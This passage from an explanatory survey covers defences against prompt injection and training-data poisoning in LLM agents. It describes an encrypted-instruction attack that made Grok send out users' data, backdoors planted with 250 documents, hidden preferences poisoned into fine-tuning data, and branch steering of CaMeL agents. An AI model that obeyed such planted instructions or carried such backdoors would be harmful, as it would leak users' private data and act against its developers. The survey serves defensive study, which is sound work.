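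This perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scoring also relied on exact matches. If the model had encoded a secret, or spelled it out with a space between the letters, the check would have let it through and the scoring would not have counted it as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells the kind of testing they recommend.

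The ninth configuration combined all the defences except the output check. It leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but its highest score was 0.10, too low for it to have revealed even one complete secret. The output check was the only defence that withstood the attacks on its own, but the weaker defences together also protected the secrets, at least from exact disclosure.

Checking replies for exact matches works only for data the developer knows about, as does blocking memorised text. It suits secrets with a fixed, distinctive form, such as passwords, access keys and card numbers, but a check for "peanut allergy" would miss "groundnuts make her ill". Very short secrets are also hard to check for, because a two-digit number appears in many harmless replies. An exact check would also miss the leaks that Fairoze and colleagues found, in which a decoder recovered a secret number from replies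 to unrelated requests.

An agent's forms, emails and web requests need the same check as its final answer. In the restaurant booking, software could block the user's card number from everything except an approved payment form. It could not protect the whole medical history this way, because nobody can list every sentence that would reveal part of it. Deep and colleagues also advise developers to keep credentials out of the model's instructions.

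### Encoded text and the Grok case

A filter can also fail because the attack is unreadable when the filter checks it. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes such an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot. The attacker put encrypted instructions on a web page, along with what Grok needed to decrypt them. A static scan, which reads text without running anything, would have found only meaningless characters in place of the instructions.

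When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypted the instructions with its code-execution tool. The instructions then reached the model as program output, and it gave them more weight than it would have given text from a stranger's page. Grok sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and messages from the conversation to the attacker by opening a web address that contained them. The user saw no warning and did not have to click on anything.

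Adversa AI, a security company, reported the problem to xAI on 3 June 2026 and could still reproduce it on 19 August. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026), published the next day, reported that the attack still worked. Adversa AI had used a related method to make Google's Gemini write content it normally refuses to write, but by August this seldom worked.

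A developer could scan the output of the code tool as well as the original page. The filter could then check the decrypted instructions, although it might still misclassify them. This would not help with simpler codes that a model can decode without running a program, because the decoded text might never appear where the filter could check it.

Blocking all unreadable text would also block harmless pages and files, which often contain encoded data. When an encrypted passage comes with instructions to decrypt it, Adversa AI recommends reviewing the passage and never blocking it automatically. Those instructions have to be readable, so a filter such as CommandSans, which deletes every instruction to an AI system, might catch them, though Adversa AI did not test this.

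Adversa AI instead recommends controlling what the agent does next. For example, the software could ask the user before the agent contacts a new web address, and show the complete address with any personal data in it. The company sells software that monitors agents in this way, but its advice also follows from the attack, which could not have stolen anything without a way to send data out.

### Writing for the training filter

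Filters on training data can face adversaries too. In data poisoning, an attacker adds material to the training data to make the model behave in ways its developer did not intend. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary testing can easily miss it. The filters that removed biology and medicine from training data were applied to text that nobody had written to get past them, so their results are weak evidence of how they would handle poisoning.

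An attacker may need very few documents to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

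The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 also made little difference. A filter's success therefore depends on the number of poisoned documents it misses. If 250 are enough for an attack, a filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents would fail against an attacker who planted 25,000.

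Souly and colleagues did not test any filters, and a filter for low-quality text would probably catch many documents full of gibberish. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that planted text must survive both web scraping and the developer's filters before it can affect a model. Further training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found with one that made a model switch from English to German. But it may not remove the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors in small models survived all the later training that turned the models into agents, even though that training used only clean data.

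A more careful attacker can make poisoned examples look ordinary. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created datasets of short, harmless-looking answers that gave a model a hidden preference for a person, country or religion. They then tried to remove the poison. For one defence, they told a language model exactly how the attack worked and what preference to look for, then used it as a filter. For another, they had a language model rewrite every answer.

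The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the attacker's choice when asked for its favourite in some category, after fine-tuning on the remaining data. For the first column of results, the researchers only removed a tenth of the examples at random. Models trained on clean data almost never named these choices.

| Hidden preference | Random removal | Fully informed filter | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
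| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed filter caught between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and none of the other main filters caught more than 6%. A less informed version of the same language model caught every example of an older attack that used a visible trigger word, so the low rates were not simply the result of bad filters. Rewriting worked better than filtering but did not reliably remove the preference.

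This attack would be harder to carry out than planting 250 web pages. Its success depended on the share of poisoned examples in the dataset, not their number, and in the main experiments every example was poisoned. An attacker would therefore need to supply a large part of a fine-tuning dataset, as a dishonest contractor might.

Poisoned examples can be hard to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied poisoning meant to make a model leak the private data it was fine-tuned on. About 2% of the original training mixture was poisoned, and the poisoned examples looked like ordinary questions and answers on the subject. Most of the filters tested found none of them. The best filter had an F1 score of 0.378 out of 1. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples a filter finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

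Testing the finished model can reveal some poisoning that the filters miss. When Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their preferences, a judging model flagged something odd in every test of a model with a simple hidden preference and in 30% of tests of a clean model. This method worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger, because the questioner would have to guess the trigger.

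## Fixed formats and single-task models

Some defences limit the information an agent can receive from outside text, or stop that text from changing the agent's plan, so they do not have to distinguish hostile text from harmless text. A developer can also use a model that was never trained to follow general instructions.

### How much a field can carry

Suppose the booking assistant needs diners' opinions of a restaurant. A separate model, with no tools and no private data, reads the reviews and gives the assistant a rating from 1 to 5. A planted review might take complete control of that model, but the model can still pass on only one of five numbers, so it can't relay an instruction such as "send the medical history".

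Engineers measure the capacity of such a channel in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A field with *N* allowed values can carry at most

log₂ *N* bits,

so the rating carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The gate between agents in *ChannelGuard* (2026) is narrower still, with a limit of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

| Field | Allowed values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
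| Nut-free menu | Yes or no | 1 bit |
| Rating | 1 to 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Time of table | 17 times, from 18:00 to 22:00 | 4.1 bits |
| Comment | Up to 30 letters and spaces | About 143 bits |

The first three fields together carry at most 7.4 bits. The comment carries almost 20 times as much, which is enough for a short command, so adding one free-text field reopens the channel. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could safely read outside documentation as a strict list of functions, with names of up to 30 characters. Willison doubts this is safe because an attacker could invent a function whose name reads as an instruction.

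A hijacked model can also give a bad restaurant a false rating of 5. If the assistant books the highest-rated restaurant, the attacker can then control the booking. To limit this, a developer can have the model rate each review separately and use ordinary code to take the median. One planted review among many honest ones then has little effect on the result, but a hundred planted reviews might change it.

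### Replacing text with numbers and choices

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on three agents in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. They had a quarantined model read the untrusted text and let it send the main agent only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. They also kept lists of values short, because an attacker could encode a message in a long series of numbers.

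The shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each review, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for how relevant it was. The calendar agent received a list of possible meeting times. The bug-fixing agent received the type of bug and the location of suspicious code, but not the bug report itself.

| Agent | Completed, no defence | Completed, fixed formats | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, fixed formats |
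|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and calendar agents lost no performance because they needed only a few numbers or times. The bug-fixing agent completed a third fewer tasks, since the explanation in a bug report often matters for the repair. Its format also took considerable testing to design.

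The shopping agent still read the rest of each product page as ordinary text, because the experiment treated only the reviews as hostile. A dishonest seller could therefore put an instruction in the product description. Jacob and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not stop an attacker from misleading the agent with false information.

### Parsing tool results into required fields

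Designing a format for every tool takes work. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, have a language model choose the format each time the agent uses a tool:

1. Before the tool runs, the model states what data it expects, what format the data should have and what limits apply. For example, an age should be a number between 0 and 120.
2. After the tool runs, the model extracts the data that fits this description and discards the rest.
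3. Some tasks need a long passage, such as an email to summarise. A further check shows the extracted text to a model and watches whether the model responds by calling a tool. If it does, a model removes the words that caused the call.

The table shows results on AgentDojo, using the most successful of three standard attacks.

| Agent's model | Completed with no attack, no defence | Completed with no attack, parsing and check | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, parsing and check |
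|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.5% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

The defence stopped almost every attack, but the Qwen3 agent completed only about half as many tasks. Much of that loss came from the further check, which often deleted harmless text. With parsing alone, Qwen3 completed 63.9% of tasks, and attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time on average.

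A language model applies the format here, so an attacker can try to fool it as they would a sanitiser. Yu and colleagues tested only fixed attacks with familiar wording, so their results are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who adapts.

They also describe an attack that their method cannot stop. A user asks the agent to send a payment to a doctor, and the agent looks up the doctor's email address but finds a planted entry with the attacker's address instead. That address still has the right format, and the agent calls only the expected tools.

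### Firewalls between agents

In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) use ordinary code to enforce the format. Their assistant negotiates with a business's own agent, which may be hostile. A "language converter" processes each incoming message:

1. A language model translates the message into fields from a fixed list, such as the price per night.
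2. Ordinary code deletes any field that is not on the list and any value of the wrong type.
3. The code replaces names with labels such as "hotel_1", and puts the real names back when the assistant replies.

A hostile message can still mislead the language model, but the code checks the model's output. If a restaurant's name were an instruction to AI systems, the assistant would receive only a label. If the restaurant asked for the user's medical history, the request would be dropped because the list has no field for it.

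Another firewall makes the user's data vaguer before the assistant sees it, for example by changing a home address to "the Paris area". Like AirGapAgent's minimiser, this firewall never reads the outsider's messages. A language model writes the rules for both firewalls from earlier conversations, so the developer does not have to list every field by hand.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the firewalls with 864 attacks in travel planning, property and insurance. The table shows results for GPT-5 on travel planning. Privacy attacks were attempts to obtain personal data, while security attacks were attempts to change the assistant's decisions or make it misuse its tools. The last column gives the share of the user's goals that the finished plan covered during privacy attacks.

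| Defence | Privacy attacks succeeded | Security attacks succeeded | Goals covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Vaguer user data | 29.3% | 30.8% | 98.8% |
| Language converter | 20.7% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% | 95.6% |

The firewalls cost GPT-5 almost nothing in completed goals. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost slightly more, with coverage falling from 90.5% to 86.7%.

Privacy attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against the firewalls and 67.3% against an adapted version of AirGapAgent, which either shares a detail in full or withholds it. This comparison probably favours the firewalls. AirGapAgent's minimiser protects data less well when a task is broad, and the task it was given covered activities, restaurants and insurance as well as travel. The test also used the same two fictional users whose conversations had supplied the firewalls' rules, though the firewalls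 protected other users almost as well.

About three-quarters of the security attacks that still worked promoted a product or extra the user did not need, usually insurance. The converter let these offers through because they used valid fields. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not try to stop false prices or ratings, and they acknowledge that the converter may make these harder to notice, since it removes pushy language that the assistant could have treated as a warning sign. They suggest comparing figures with a trusted source and flagging implausible offers, such as a five-star hotel in central Paris for €30 a night.

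Fixed fields suit businesses that exchange the same kinds of information each time. The lists for the three subjects had between 112 and 217 fields. A conversation about an open-ended problem would need much more free text, which the converter could only replace with labels.

### Dropping the user's prompt

Sometimes the hostile text is in the user's message, because the user is the attacker or pasted it from somewhere else. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to make it offer a large discount. Under their context-minimisation pattern, the chatbot turns the message into a database query, and the software then deletes the message from the context. The chatbot writes its reply from the query's results, without the demand for a discount in its context.

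This protects the reply only if the hostile text cannot get into the query or its results. In another example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a medical chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms and consults a database or a doctor. The software deletes the patient's message, but a free-text summary could still carry an instruction from it. They suggest deleting the summary too, or restricting it to fixed fields.

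The reply also cannot address anything the query left out. If a diner asks a restaurant's chatbot for a table and mentions a birthday, but the query omits the birthday, the chatbot cannot mention it when confirming the booking. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not measure how much this affects a chatbot's usefulness.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2025, lets an agent work with free text but prevents that text from adding steps to the agent's plan. It extends Willison's "dual LLM" pattern of 2023, in which one model plans and another reads. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

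1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program to carry out the task.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When the program needs to interpret outside text, the software calls a quarantined model that has no tools.
3. The software stores the quarantined model's answers as variables. The program can use them, but the privileged model never sees what they contain.
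4. The software tracks where each value came from, and can check it against a security policy before passing it to a tool.

If *u* is the user's request, *D* the tool descriptions and *x* the outside text, the program is

P(*u*, *D*).

Nothing on a web page can add a step to the program, because *x* is not an input to P. A poisoned tool description could add one, because the privileged model takes *D* as input.

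For the restaurant booking, the program might open the restaurant's page, have the quarantined model find the first free table after seven, and send the form with the user's name and phone number. An instruction to include the medical history would have no effect because the program never opens that record.

CaMeL's security policies are a form of information-flow control. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. For example, only the user and the invitees might be allowed to read a calendar event, so a policy could stop the agent from sending the event's details to a restaurant.

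According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop in performance when several agents worked together on professional tasks. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of it, so the researchers had to document the exact format of each tool's results.

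### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives instructions to another. In one experiment, a coordinating agent collected information about job applicants from a database and asked another agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction, which the coordinating agent's program copied into its request. The receiving agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' information to an outsider.

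Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by separating instructions from data. In their version, software stops agents from sending each other instructions that depend on a tool's output. Agents pass the data separately, in variables that the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read.

They tested both versions on AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents, with 949 attacks for each model. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the new version. On the professional tasks, the new version lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points.

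GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this test cannot measure how much CaMeL protects it. The argument for using CaMeL with such a model is that the limits it places on the program do not depend on how an attack is worded.

### False data and branch steering

CaMeL fixes the possible steps in advance, but outside text can still influence which ones the agent takes. If the program has the agent try a second restaurant when the first is full, a false notice that the first is full will send the agent to the second. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering.

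CaMeL has been adapted for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The privileged model has to plan for pop-ups, failed clicks and other surprises without seeing the screen, so its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The adapted agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. The attacker had not added any steps to the program. Policies are harder to apply here than in AgentDojo, because a click can do almost anything, depending on what is on the screen.

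*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes limiting the websites and tools that each branch can use. If the task needs a critical value that neither the user nor an approved source has supplied, the system asks the user for it.

False data can also change what an agent sends, even if it follows the same steps. If a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to a manager, text planted in a calendar event can alter the email. A policy can check who receives the email, but not whether the schedule is accurate.

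The policy itself can reveal information. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that whether a policy blocks a run can depend on a secret. For example, if a policy blocked bookings only for users with a particular medical condition, a missing booking would suggest that the user had it. This leaks at most one bit per run, but an attacker who can cause many runs may learn more.

### Tasks that the plan cannot foresee

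CaMeL struggles with context-dependent tasks, such as doing whatever Alice requested in her email, because the privileged model that writes its program cannot read the email to find out which steps to include. If emails could add steps to the program, an attacker could add steps by emailing the user.

Common tests contain few context-dependent tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that this makes defences that isolate or reject outside text look more useful than they are. They created a benchmark with five kinds of context-dependent task. None of the eight defences they tested combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay.

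The system can show Alice's email to the user, who then states the request in their own words. The privileged model can plan from that, but the user has to do some of the work they wanted the agent to do.

### Jatmo

Jatmo, a method from 2023, changes what the model learns instead of what it reads. Its name comes from "jack of all trades, master of one". Most assistants learn to follow general instructions in a round of training after pretraining. Jatmo skips that round:

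1. The developer chooses a base model, which has finished pretraining but has not been trained to follow instructions.
2. An ordinary assistant carries out a single task, such as summarising reviews, on many examples.
3. The developer fine-tunes the base model on the examples and the assistant's answers, without including the instruction.

An ordinary model's answer is F(*p*, *d*), where *p* is the prompt and *d* the data. A Jatmo model's answer is Fₜ(*d*), where *t* is the one task it learned, so there is no prompt for an attacker to imitate. This is a form of knowledge minimisation, because the developer does not train the model to follow instructions, a skill the task does not need.

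*Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (Suri and McCrae, 2025) reports that the early Jatmo models performed their tasks about as well as ordinary models and were much harder to hijack. Those tests used simple attacks, so Suri and McCrae trained three new models to summarise product reviews and attacked them with systematically varied injections. Half of the injections were meant to make the model add a particular word to its summary, and the others requested the current date. In the table, summary quality is the overlap with a reference summary, from 0 to 1.

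| Model | Summary quality | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, Jatmo | 0.29 | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, Jatmo | 0.33 | 11.1% |
| Qwen 4B, Jatmo | 0.43 | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 0.88 | 100% |

Jatmo reduced attack success by at least three-quarters, but the models that wrote better summaries were also easier to hijack. Four models are too few to establish a general trend. GPT-3.5 wrote the example summaries, which probably raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's quality score.

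The Jatmo models could still follow some instructions because their pretraining data contained so many, for example in how-to guides and programming forums. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' view that a model can learn a general tendency from almost any text. Injections that mixed languages or mentioned computer code were sometimes especially effective.

Jatmo's main drawback is its lack of generality. *DataSentinel* (2025) notes that the developer has to fine-tune a model for every task. A booking assistant could not work this way, because its users make many different requests. But a Jatmo model could turn restaurant reviews into ratings for the assistant, and ordinary code could reject any answer except a number from 1 to 5. An injection that hijacked the model could then change the rating but could not give the assistant an instruction.
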